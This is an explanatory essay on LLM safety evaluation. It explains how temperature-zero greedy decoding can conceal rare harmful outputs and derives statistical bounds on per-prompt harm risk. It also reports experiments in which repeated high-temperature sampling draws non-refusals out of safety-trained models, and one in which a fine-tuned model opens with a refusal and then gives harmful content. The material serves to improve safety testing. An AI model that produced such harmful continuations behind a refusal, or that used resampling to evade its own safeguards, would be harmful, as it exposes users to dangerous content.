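# What a single temperature-zero run can and cannot show about a language model's risk

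## How temperature zero turns a distribution into one answer

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot that runs on such a model usually picks its answer at random according to those probabilities, so two people who type the same question can get different replies. Safety testers want to know how often the replies are harmful. Many of them switch the randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, then record a single answer to each question.

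*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) prints two answers that Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B gave to a request for instructions on making a convincing fake ID or passport. One is a refusal that begins "I can't provide information". The other begins "I can provide you with general information", warns that forgery is illegal, and then starts a list of steps. The paper does not report which answer the model gives at temperature zero, but it is probably the refusal, since at that setting the model answered only 1.6% of the benchmark's 313 requests harmfully. A tester who ran the request once at temperature zero and got the refusal would record a pass without seeing that the model can also give the second answer.

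Such cases are not rare. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, collected prompts that seven open models refused at temperature zero and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 2, a very high setting. The share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%. Not all of these answers were harmful, because the test set also included harmless questions that a model might refuse needlessly.

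### Tokens, scores and the draw

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how it generates text. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a special token that ends the answer.

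Aboulalaâ suggests picturing the draw as a dart landing at random on a line of length one, cut into pieces that are each as long as one token's probability. A random-number generator determines where the dart lands. The generator's starting value, the seed, fixes the whole series of throws, so testers who want several different answers to one prompt change the seed.

The probability of a complete answer, called its path probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The output distribution is the set of all possible answers to a prompt, with their probabilities under stated settings. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all, and testers learn about the distribution mainly by drawing answers from it.

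### What temperature does

Temperature acts before the draw. The software divides every score z by the temperature T and only then applies softmax, so that the probability of token v becomes

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. An equivalent recipe starts from the probabilities at T = 1: raise each to the power 1/T, then rescale them to add up to one.

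Suppose a model has only three candidates for its next token, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the power is one half, and taking square roots brings the three probabilities closer together.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
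| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00000002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the ratios. At T = 1, the second token is half as probable as the first. At temperature T, the ratio is one half to the power 1/T, which is a quarter at T = 0.5 and 1 in 1,024 at T = 0.1. Any ratio below one approaches zero as T does, so all the probability ends up on the most probable token, or is split evenly if two tokens tie exactly for first place. At T = 0 itself, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token at every step. This rule is called greedy decoding, and the one answer it produces for a prompt is the greedy answer.

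Greedy decoding replaces a model's output distribution with a degenerate distribution, in which one outcome has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. A tester cannot recover the original distribution from the resulting token. For example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) both become (1, 0, 0), so the tester sees the same token in either case.

Greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. As Aboulalaâ points out, choosing the most probable token at each step does not necessarily maximise the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding takes X and produces an answer with probability 0.30, missing the answer through Y, which has probability 0.36. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) first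 defines the greedy answer correctly, token by token, but its formal treatment of safety risk later defines it as the most probable answer.

Deployed systems often truncate the distribution as well as adjusting the temperature. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both discard the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities. Systems do this because a positive temperature never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer is almost certain to contain one, and the model then chooses every later token based on text that includes the mistake.

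Truncation can also remove a route to a harmful answer, but whether it does can depend on the temperature, which software conventionally applies first. With top-p at 0.9, the third token in the table is removed at T = 1 because the first two already reach a total probability of 0.9. At T = 2, the first two reach only about 0.81, so the third stays in. A statement about how often a model gives harmful answers therefore needs to include all the decoding settings.

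### Counting harmful answers

A person, a fixed rule or another model has to judge which answers count as harmful. Angell and colleagues used a model that grades answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. The refusal in the fake-ID example scored 0 and the other answer scored exactly 0.75, so a slightly stricter threshold would have counted both as harmless. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two models label the same answers as refusal, partial help or compliance, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. That much disagreement matters a good deal when only a few answers in a hundred are harmful.

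Once the judge and the decoding settings are fixed, each prompt has a query risk q, the probability that one answer sampled at the deployed settings is harmful. Angell and colleagues write it as the probability that h(x; c) = 1, where c is the prompt, x is an answer drawn from the model, and h is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the three-token example, suppose the third token opens a harmful answer and the other two open harmless ones. The query risk is then 0.19 at temperature 2, 0.10 at temperature 1 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero it is 0, and it would still be 0 if the third token had started with a probability of 0.3.

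A small q still matters when a model answers many people. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or one harmful answer a day on average. Tail risk is the danger from answers that are improbable in any one draw but likely to appear over many.

### Variation between prompts and between answers

A benchmark run at temperature zero measures variation between prompts, but not variation between answers to the same prompt. The 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B means that about five of 313 requests got a harmful greedy answer and the others did not. Larsen ran one request for harmful instructions 20 times and counted three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. A single greedy run would have produced only one label. The 20 runs covered four temperatures with five seeds each, so the split does not estimate q at any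 one setting.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, expresses the variance of a score as the variance of the prompts' average scores plus the average variance of the answers within a prompt. Setting the temperature to zero removes the second term, but Miller advises against doing this to make a benchmark more precise. The guide gives two small examples with true-or-false questions, which also apply to harmless and harmful answers if a single token determines whether the answer is harmful.

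In the first, the probability of a harmless answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. At temperature 1, the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, every prompt with a probability above one half always gets a harmless answer, and every other prompt always gets a harmful one. The variance within prompts falls to zero and the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. But the tester is worse off in one respect, because drawing more answers per prompt at temperature 1 would average out the variance within prompts, while redrawing can't reduce the variance between them.

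In the second example, greedy decoding changes the average rate of harm. The probability of a harmless answer is spread evenly across prompts from 1/3 to 1, so sampled answers are harmful one time in three. Greedy answers are harmful only for prompts where that probability is below one half, which are a quarter of the total. A greedy benchmark would therefore show a harm rate of 25%, while users would see 33%. If the probabilities instead run from 0 to 2/3, the greedy rate is too high, at 75% compared with 67% for sampling. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and greedy decoding doesn't round their probabilities as neatly, but the greater length doesn't make the two rates agree.

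### Why testers decode greedily

The most obvious reason to generate only one greedy answer per request is cost. For 313 requests, that means 313 answers to generate and judge, while the 10,000 samples per request that Angell and colleagues drew come to more than three million for each model. An individual answer isn't always cheaper at temperature zero, though. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of models that write code for 3D objects, found that Google's small Gemini 3 Flash Lite used far more "thinking" tokens (reasoning text produced before the answer) at temperature zero, about 63,000 per task.

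Testers also want results that others can reproduce and compare. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's cultural knowledge by altering its internal activations. The study used temperature zero so that a change in the score would reflect the alteration rather than random sampling, which is a sound reason when testing whether an intervention had any effect. But even temperature-zero results are only approximately reproducible. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped between identical greedy runs because of how the hardware groups its calculations.

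Greedy decoding can remove a small amount of noise while shifting the result by a large amount. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how well models convert nested expressions to another form and back, justifies greedy decoding as a way to eliminate variation between seeds. In its own check on the model Phi-4, that variation was under 1.5 percentage points at every temperature, but accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature zero to 13.9% at temperature 1. The temperature-zero figure is the right one for someone who will run the model at that setting, but it overstates accuracy at temperature 1 by more than 20 points.

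Some researchers already choose the decoding setting to suit what they are testing. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses greedy decoding on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks to get "objective and reproducible outputs", but samples at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 to test harmlessness. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless call greedy decoding the de facto standard in many safety evaluations. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) likewise complain that most evaluations of all kinds rely on greedy answers, while most applications sample. Gemini's documented default temperature is 1, according to *3DCodeBench*.

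But if a product decodes greedily, users will get the refusal of the fake-ID request, apart from the hardware effects. To make other products behave more like this, Howard and colleagues propose that the software first check how the greedy answer begins. If it is a refusal, the software returns it; otherwise, it samples as usual. Among requests refused under greedy decoding, this raised the share that were also refused in the delivered answer from 91.9% to 98.3% at temperature 2.

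## What can be derived from one temperature-zero run

If a deployed product samples its answers, the judge's label on one greedy answer puts almost no limit on the query risk q. If only two one-token answers are possible, the greedy one has a probability of at least one half, so a harmless greedy answer means q is at most one half. With m possible one-token answers, the greedy one can have a probability as low as 1/m, so q can be as high as 1 - 1/m even if that answer is harmless. Real models have so many possible answers that this bound is close to 1. The tester can get a tighter limit by also recording the probability of each token in the answer.

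### Bounds from the path probability

Let P be the path probability of the greedy answer. The tester has to compute it at the deployed settings, because at temperature zero every greedy token has probability 1. At the deployed settings, the greedy answer is one of the answers that users can get, and they get it with probability P. If it is harmless, at least P of the output distribution is harmless, so

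q ≤ 1 - P.

If it is harmful, then

q ≥ P.

Both bounds are certain once the judge has labelled the answer, and they require no repeat runs or assumptions about the other answers. Top-k and top-p truncation can only tighten them, because it never discards the most probable token, and rescaling never lowers that token's probability.

The upper bound on q is useful for a short, confident refusal. If it has ten tokens with probability 0.99 each, P is 0.90, so q is at most about 10%. For an answer of 300 tokens with probability 0.95 each, the bounds are too loose to rule out anything a tester would worry about. P is 0.95^300, or about 2 in 10 million, so q is at most 99.99998% if the answer is harmless and at least 0.00002% if it is harmful.

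Real models often spread their probability more widely than this. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor" of several models, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step (the exponential of the average entropy per token). On exam questions in science, engineering and mathematics, six models had branching factors of 1.23 to 1.35 at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28, which means that a typical sampled answer of 300 tokens has a probability of less than one in 10^32. The greedy answer is usually more probable than a typical one, but even with an average probability of 0.9 per token, a 300-token answer would have a probability of only about 2 in 10^14.

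The bounds are weak because they allow every answer except the greedy one to be as bad as possible, even if it is the same refusal with one word changed. But a model can refuse nearly every time even if it has thousands of ways to word the refusal and each is improbable. The exam results suggest that the substance of an answer can stay fairly stable while the wording varies. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 78.5% of the questions right at the settings above and 75.9% at temperature 1 without truncation. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell further, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

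### When one early token decides

Testers can get around the problem of wording by grouping answers according to how they begin. Let r be the probability, at the deployed settings, that an answer opens with a refusal such as "I cannot", and let a be the share of those answers that turn out harmful anyway. The other answers could all be harmful, so

q ≤ (1 - r) + r × a.

If answers that open with a refusal are never harmful, a is zero and the bound is 1 - r. If the probability of a refusal opening is 0.95, q is then at most 5%, however long the answers are. If the opening is a single token, the greedy run produces r, because the software computes the probabilities of all possible first tokens before it picks one.

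*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a refusal metric of this kind, which adds up the first-position probabilities of a list of refusal tokens. The choice of tokens matters, because a token that often begins refusals can also begin compliant replies. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the token with the highest average is "Here", at only 0.26. But both replies to the fake-ID request began with "I can", one continuing to "I can't provide" and the other to "I can provide". Token-by-token predictions in Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, show that Llama-3.1-8B writes "can't" as two tokens, "can" and "'t". The two replies therefore first differ at the third token, and a bound based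 on the probability of "I" would be wrong.

Tian and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of 22 whole phrases that open a refusal, and got averages of 0.52 to 0.92 for five safety-trained models that can write code. If none of those openings led to harm, the average q would be at most 48% for the model with the lowest average and 8% for the model with the highest. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains models to begin every reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a response. The probability of the refusal token then measures the model's tendency to refuse, although the link between the token and the text that follows is "not guaranteed".

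A tester cannot estimate a, the share of refusal openings that lead to harm, from one run and needs other evidence. For two older chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, a was close to zero. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made both models begin their answers to 330 harmful instructions with a refusal phrase, and GPT-4 judged none of the answers harmful. With the same openings, versions without safety training gave harmful answers 1.0% to 16.4% of the time, depending on the model and the phrase.

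After further training, a model can open with a refusal and still give harmful content. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful cybersecurity examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the probability of a refusal opening was still above 0.9, but 22 of those 32 answers began with a refusal and went on to harmful content. If a is 69% and r is 0.95, the upper bound on q rises from 5% to 70%.

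If the answer is a single token, as with a yes-or-no question, the tester doesn't need a bound, because q is the probability of the harmful token. Miller recommends reading this probability directly whenever a benchmark question needs no written reasoning. Doing so removes the noise of sampling without changing the temperature.

### Understatement and overstatement

If we score a harmless greedy answer 0 and a harmful one 1, the score can differ widely from q, the probability that a sampled answer is harmful. Suppose a long answer contains 20 decisions, each with a 95% chance of a harmless option and a 5% chance of a harmful one, and a single harmful choice makes the whole answer harmful. Greedy decoding takes the harmless option all 20 times and scores 0. A sampled answer stays harmless with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so q is 64%.

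That figure is for temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the harmful option falls from 5% to 0.28%, and q falls to about 5%. At temperature 2, the probability of the harmful option rises to 19%, and q is 98%. The greedy score is 0 in all three cases.

Aboulalaâ compares the greedy path to a run of heads from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Similarly, a greedy answer is what the model writes if it never makes an unlikely choice, but a long sampled answer nearly always contains some unlikely choices.

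In an ordinary refusal, most of the risk probably lies in how the answer opens, rather than being spread equally across 20 decisions as in the example. Qi and colleagues found that safety training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, leaving fewer real choices near the end. Tasks with many steps may be closer to the example. When Yang and colleagues inserted an unexpected event partway through a simulated task, the branching factor rose again.

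Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If the harmful option has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding picks it every time and scores 1, although 49 in 100 users would get a harmless answer. The error can be larger when there are more options. Suppose a model refuses in three wordings with a probability of 20% each, and complies in one wording with a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks the compliant answer and scores 1, but q is only 40%. Tian and colleagues list 22 refusal openings, which suggests that real models divide their refusals among many wordings.

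### The greedy answer and the most probable answer

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable whole answer, and the answer it produces can get the opposite label. Suppose a model opens with "I" 55% of the time and "Sure" 45% of the time. After "I", it writes one of many refusals, each with a probability of at most 20%. After "Sure", it writes the same harmful text 80% of the time. The greedy answer is a refusal with a probability of at most 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11, while the harmful text has a probability of 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36.

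Testing the most probable whole answer would be no better, because that answer is sometimes empty, which is harmless but gives a tester no information about what users will read. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation methods, cites experiments with translation models in which exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty sequence. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) extended exact search to LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that an empty result was more likely when the prompt was more open-ended. If the token that ends an answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at the first position, the empty answer is still about 50 times as probable as the 300-token answer at 0.95 per token.

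### One greedy answer or one random draw

If a tester collects only one answer per prompt, a random draw is a worse estimate of a single prompt's q, the probability of a harmful answer, than a greedy answer is when q is small, even though the random draw comes from the distribution that users face. Suppose q = 1% and the greedy answer is harmless. The greedy score of 0 is off by 0.01, so its squared error is 0.0001. A random draw scores 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. That is right on average, but the expected squared error is q(1 - q) = 0.0099, 99 times as large.

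More generally, the greedy score has a smaller expected squared error than a random draw whenever the greedy answer has the label that most sampled answers get. In the example with 20 decisions, the greedy answer has a different label from most sampled answers, and the greedy score has a squared error of 0.41, compared with an expected 0.23 for a random draw.

Over a whole benchmark, however, one random draw per prompt can estimate the harm rate more accurately than greedy testing. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a q of 1% and a harmless greedy answer. Greedy testing gives a harm rate of 0%. One random draw per prompt gives about ten harmful answers, or 1%, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Errors in both directions largely cancel in the average of the random draws. Every greedy score is one percentage point too low, so their average is too, however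 many prompts there are. In this example, the random draws have the smaller expected squared error once the benchmark has more than 99 prompts.

The greedy result can also look more precise than it is. The standard error of a rate s over N prompts is usually estimated as √(s(1 - s)/N), which is zero when s is zero. A tester who applied this formula to the greedy benchmark would report a harm rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

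But one random draw per prompt does not show which prompts are risky. In the example, it flags about ten of the 1,000 prompts, and a second round would flag mostly different ones. To compare individual prompts, a tester needs several draws from each, so a fixed number of draws covers fewer prompts.

### Repeated runs and independent draws

If decoding is fully deterministic, repeating the same greedy test returns the same answer whatever the value of q, so the second run can't be evidence for one value over another. Similarly, Miller points out that if the scores within a group of related benchmark questions are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation.

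On real hardware, small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A tester who sees the answer change between greedy runs can conclude that two tokens were close, but can't estimate q from how often it changes.

Independent random draws do add information. The probability that n draws are all harmless is (1 - q)^n. If a tester has seen n harmless draws and no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 - q)^n = 0.05 gives

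upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

| Harmless draws, with no harmful ones | 95% upper bound on q |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n. It is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Scholten and colleagues use to put an upper limit on the probability that a model leaks information. The Clopper-Pearson bound also covers records that include failures. For example, one harmful answer in 100 draws gives an upper bound of 4.66%. A tester who always follows this procedure will set the bound below the true q at most 5% of the time.

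This formula assumes random draws from the deployed distribution, so it doesn't apply to greedy answers. In the example with 20 decisions, a tester could run the greedy test 100 times, see 100 harmless answers, and enter them as independent samples. The formula would then give an upper bound of 2.95% for a prompt whose q is 64%.

### Risk over many draws

If each answer is harmful with probability q, then k independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 - q)^k. The k-draw risk, the probability that at least one is harmful, is therefore 1 - (1 - q)^k.

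| q | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each draw has probability q of giving a harmful answer, the risk of at least one harmful answer in k draws is roughly k times q while that product is well below 1. With more draws, the risk rises more slowly towards 100%. At q = 1%, it reaches 50% after 69 draws.

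A clean record also gives little assurance about future use. After 100 harmless draws, the upper bound on q is 2.95%, and if q were that high, the next 100 draws would include a harmful answer with probability 95%. The same probability applies to the next n draws after any n harmless ones, because the bound is defined as the q at which n harmless draws have a probability of 5%. Real reassurance requires many more test draws than the number of times people will send the prompt.

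The formula assumes that the draws are independent, as when different users send the same prompt in separate conversations. It doesn't apply when a user argues with a refusal, because each new message changes the text the model is responding to.

The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, so a benchmark's average q is not enough to calculate its k-draw risk. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a q of 1%. With 100 draws per prompt, about 63% of the prompts will produce at least one harmful answer. Now suppose that ten prompts always produce a harmful answer and the other 990 never do. The average q is still 1%, but only 1% of the prompts will produce a harmful answer, however many draws the tester takes. Greedy testing gives the correct 1% in the second case but can give 0% in the first.

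### The argument of Joshi and colleagues

Joshi and colleagues base their case against greedy safety testing on k-draw risk, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is harmful. They say that "greedy safety checks systematically underestimate risk", and call this a deterministic illusion. Their formal argument concerns a single prompt. If the greedy answer is harmless, a tester who looks only at that answer reports a risk of zero. But if each sampled answer is harmful with probability q, the true k-draw risk is 1 - (1 - q)^k. When q is at least some positive number ε, the tester's report is therefore too low by at least 1 - (1 - ε)^k. With ε at 1% and k at 16, that is about 15 percentage points.

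The proof is correct, but it assumes that the greedy answer is harmless. In that case, the tester reports a risk of 0, which underestimates any actual risk. If the greedy answer is harmful, the tester reports a risk of 1, which overestimates the actual risk by (1 - q)^k, the probability that all k draws are harmless. If each draw has a 51% chance of being harmful (q = 0.51), the overestimate is 49 percentage points for one draw and 0.3 for eight.

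Joshi and colleagues go from single prompts to a whole benchmark by sorting the prompts into three groups. In the first, the greedy answer is harmful. In the second, which they call concealed risk, the greedy answer is harmless but at least one of k random draws is harmful. In the third, all the answers are harmless. They calculate the k-draw risk by adding the first two groups, so the gap between it and the greedy harm rate is the concealed risk, which can never be negative.

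But the sum is right only if every prompt with a harmful greedy answer also produces at least one harmful random draw. Joshi and colleagues say this will "typically" happen. If q is 51%, it almost always happens in eight draws. The greedy answer can also be harmful when q is much lower, if the probability of a harmless answer is split among many wordings. If q is 10%, all eight draws are harmless 43% of the time.

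Whether greedy testing overstates or understates risk also depends on the number of draws, k. In Miller's example with harmless probabilities from 0 to 2/3, the greedy harm rate of 75% overstates the 67% for one random draw. With two draws per prompt, the probability of at least one harmful answer averages 85%, so the same greedy result understates it. The claim that greedy testing understates risk therefore becomes more accurate as k grows. With unlimited draws, every prompt whose probability of harm, q, is above zero eventually produces a harmful answer, so greedy testing can't overstate the harm rate.

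The comparison also combines two effects: switching from greedy decoding to random sampling, and drawing more than once. Joshi and colleagues plot k-draw risk against k and describe the curve at k = 1 as greedy evaluation, but one random draw is harmful with probability q, while the greedy score is always 0 or 1. If q is 1% and the greedy answer is harmless, switching to one random draw raises the risk from 0 to 1%, and increasing the number of draws to 16 raises it to 15%. Most of the gap comes from the repeated draws, and a tester who took a single random draw would usually see a harmless answer too.

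Joshi and colleagues measure the size of the illusion with an index, which is k-draw risk minus the greedy harm rate, divided by k-draw risk. The index measures the share of the risk that the greedy test misses, not the size of that risk. If the greedy harm rate is zero, the index is about 1 whether the k-draw risk is 60% or 0.01%. In Miller's example with one draw, the index is negative. Joshi and colleagues also say that the illusion grows as models become more capable. Capability does not appear in the derivation, so that claim depends on their results for particular models, which a table caption describes as simulations.

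The argument also depends on the deployed system using sampling. If the system decodes greedily, the risk for a tested prompt is 0 or 1 however many people send it, and one greedy run measures it correctly, apart from hardware effects. Even when the system samples, q can be exactly zero if top-k or top-p truncation excludes every harmful answer, and then a harmless greedy score is also correct.

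## Experiments that sample behind a safe greedy answer

The risk behind a harmless greedy answer depends on the query risk q, the probability that one sampled answer is harmful. Angell and colleagues made the most direct comparison of greedy and sampled answers. They collected one greedy answer to each request from five models, then sampled 10,000 answers to the same requests.

### One greedy answer and 10,000 samples

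Angell and colleagues took their requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 questions that a safe model should refuse, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They didn't use jailbreaks, which are rewordings or disguises meant to get past a model's safety training. All five models had received such training. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, apparently without top-k or top-p truncation.

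| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from about five requests to about 230. Olmo-3-7B did best on both measures. It gave only one harmful greedy answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 56 requests in 10,000 samples.

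More sampling also changed which of two models looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% under greedy decoding. In a smaller test with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, 17% of the requests got a harmful answer from Qwen and 11% from Llama. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and at 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse. This is probably because Qwen has more requests with a q of around 1% or above, whose harmful answers show up early, while Llama has more with a q between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people will send each request.

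All five are fairly small open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and they were tested on single requests rather than conversations. The percentages may not hold for larger or newer systems.

### What one harmful answer in 10,000 measures

A request is counted in the last column of the table if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. If q is 1 in 1,000, the request is almost certain to be counted. If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 63%, and if q is 1 in 100,000, it is about 10%. So the column gives, very roughly, the share of requests with a q above 1 in 10,000. For a request with exactly one harmful answer, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

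This is different from the average risk, which is the harm rate that users would see if each request were sent once. The counts do put limits on that average. With k draws, a request's chance of at least one harmful answer is never below q, because the first draw alone has that chance, and never above k × q. If a share s of the requests produced a harmful answer, then, apart from sampling error,

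s/k ≤ average q ≤ s.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the 74.0% at 10,000 samples gives limits of 0.0074% and 74%, which is hardly informative. The 11% at 100 samples narrows the range to 0.11% to 11%, if the 100 requests are typical of the rest. The model's greedy harm rate of 1.6% falls inside that range. The greedy harm rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 also fall inside their ranges, which are 0.17% to 17% and 0.05% to 5%.

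These counts therefore don't show whether greedy testing understated or overstated the harm rate for single sampled answers. They show a large understatement only for requests that people send hundreds or thousands of times. To estimate q for each request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference.

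*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found more harmful behaviour with more samples per prompt, but with diminishing returns. It suggests that a moderate number of samples can capture most high-risk behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 11% at 100 samples to 74% at 10,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the explanation may be that a curve can level off and then climb again. Suppose 10% of requests have a q of 10%, 60% have a q of 1 in 5,000, and the rest never produce harm. After 50 samples per request, 10.5% of the requests have produced a harmful answer, and after 100 samples, 11.2%. A tester who stopped there would think the curve had flattened, but at 10,000 samples the share is 62%.

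### False alarms by the judge

The judge gives a verdict on each of the 10,000 answers to a request, and a single wrong verdict can add a safe request to the count. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and its errors are independent. A request with a q of zero then gets at least one false alarm with probability 1 - 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. That is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, so in principle a judge that is right about 99.99% of harmless answers could produce that result from a model that never gives a harmful answer.

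Missing a harmful answer affects the count less than marking a safe answer as harmful. If a request has 50 harmful answers, the judge can miss 49 of them and the request is still counted.

Few judges are likely to be that accurate. The two models that labelled answers for Larsen gave different labels to about one in nine. The judge in the 10,000-sample experiment is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. It is instructed to grade how much an answer would help a malicious user from 1 to 5, with grades 2 to 4 covering partial help that may be incomplete, vague or incorrect. The threshold of 0.75 on the 0-to-1 scale appears to correspond to a grade of 4, so an answer can count as harmful without being complete or correct.

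Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes. Their appendix includes the judge's instructions and a few graded answers, but no audit comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. A partial audit would be manageable, since reading the highest-scoring answer to every request in the last column would mean reading fewer than 900 answers for all five models.

The smaller test, with 100 samples, gives some evidence that false alarms alone don't explain the results. The table assumes that the models never gave a harmful answer and that the judge's error rate was the same for every request to a given model. It shows the error rate that would reproduce each result at 10,000 samples, and the result that rate would produce at 100.

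| Model | False alarms needed per 10,000 answers | Share of requests this predicts at 100 samples | Share observed at 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 1.3% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.0% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 5% |

The observed shares are 8 to 17 times higher than the predicted ones, so evenly spread errors can explain only a small part of the results from 100 samples. Such errors could still explain much of the rise between 100 and 10,000 samples.

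However, that would require the error rate to differ between models. If all five had the same rate, the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B would limit it to at most about 2 false alarms per 100,000 answers, and only about 18% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B would then get one. Different rates are quite possible, since models word their refusals differently. The errors may also cluster on certain requests, such as those where even a harmless answer has to discuss a dangerous subject, and the comparison can't rule that out.

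False alarms matter most where harm is rarest. If the judge raises one false alarm per 10,000 answers, a request with a q of 1% produces about 100 correct alarms for every false one. If q is 1 in 100,000, ten out of every eleven alarms are false. Very large samples are useful mainly for finding requests like the second one, so they require a judge with a much lower false-alarm rate than an ordinary benchmark does.

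The choice of judge can change a result considerably. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at temperature 0.8 with top-k and top-p truncation. One judge was a keyword check, which counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By that standard, all 50 requests got at least one harmful answer. The other judge, the model Qwen3-30B, assessed whether each answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was, and found a harmful answer to only half of the requests.

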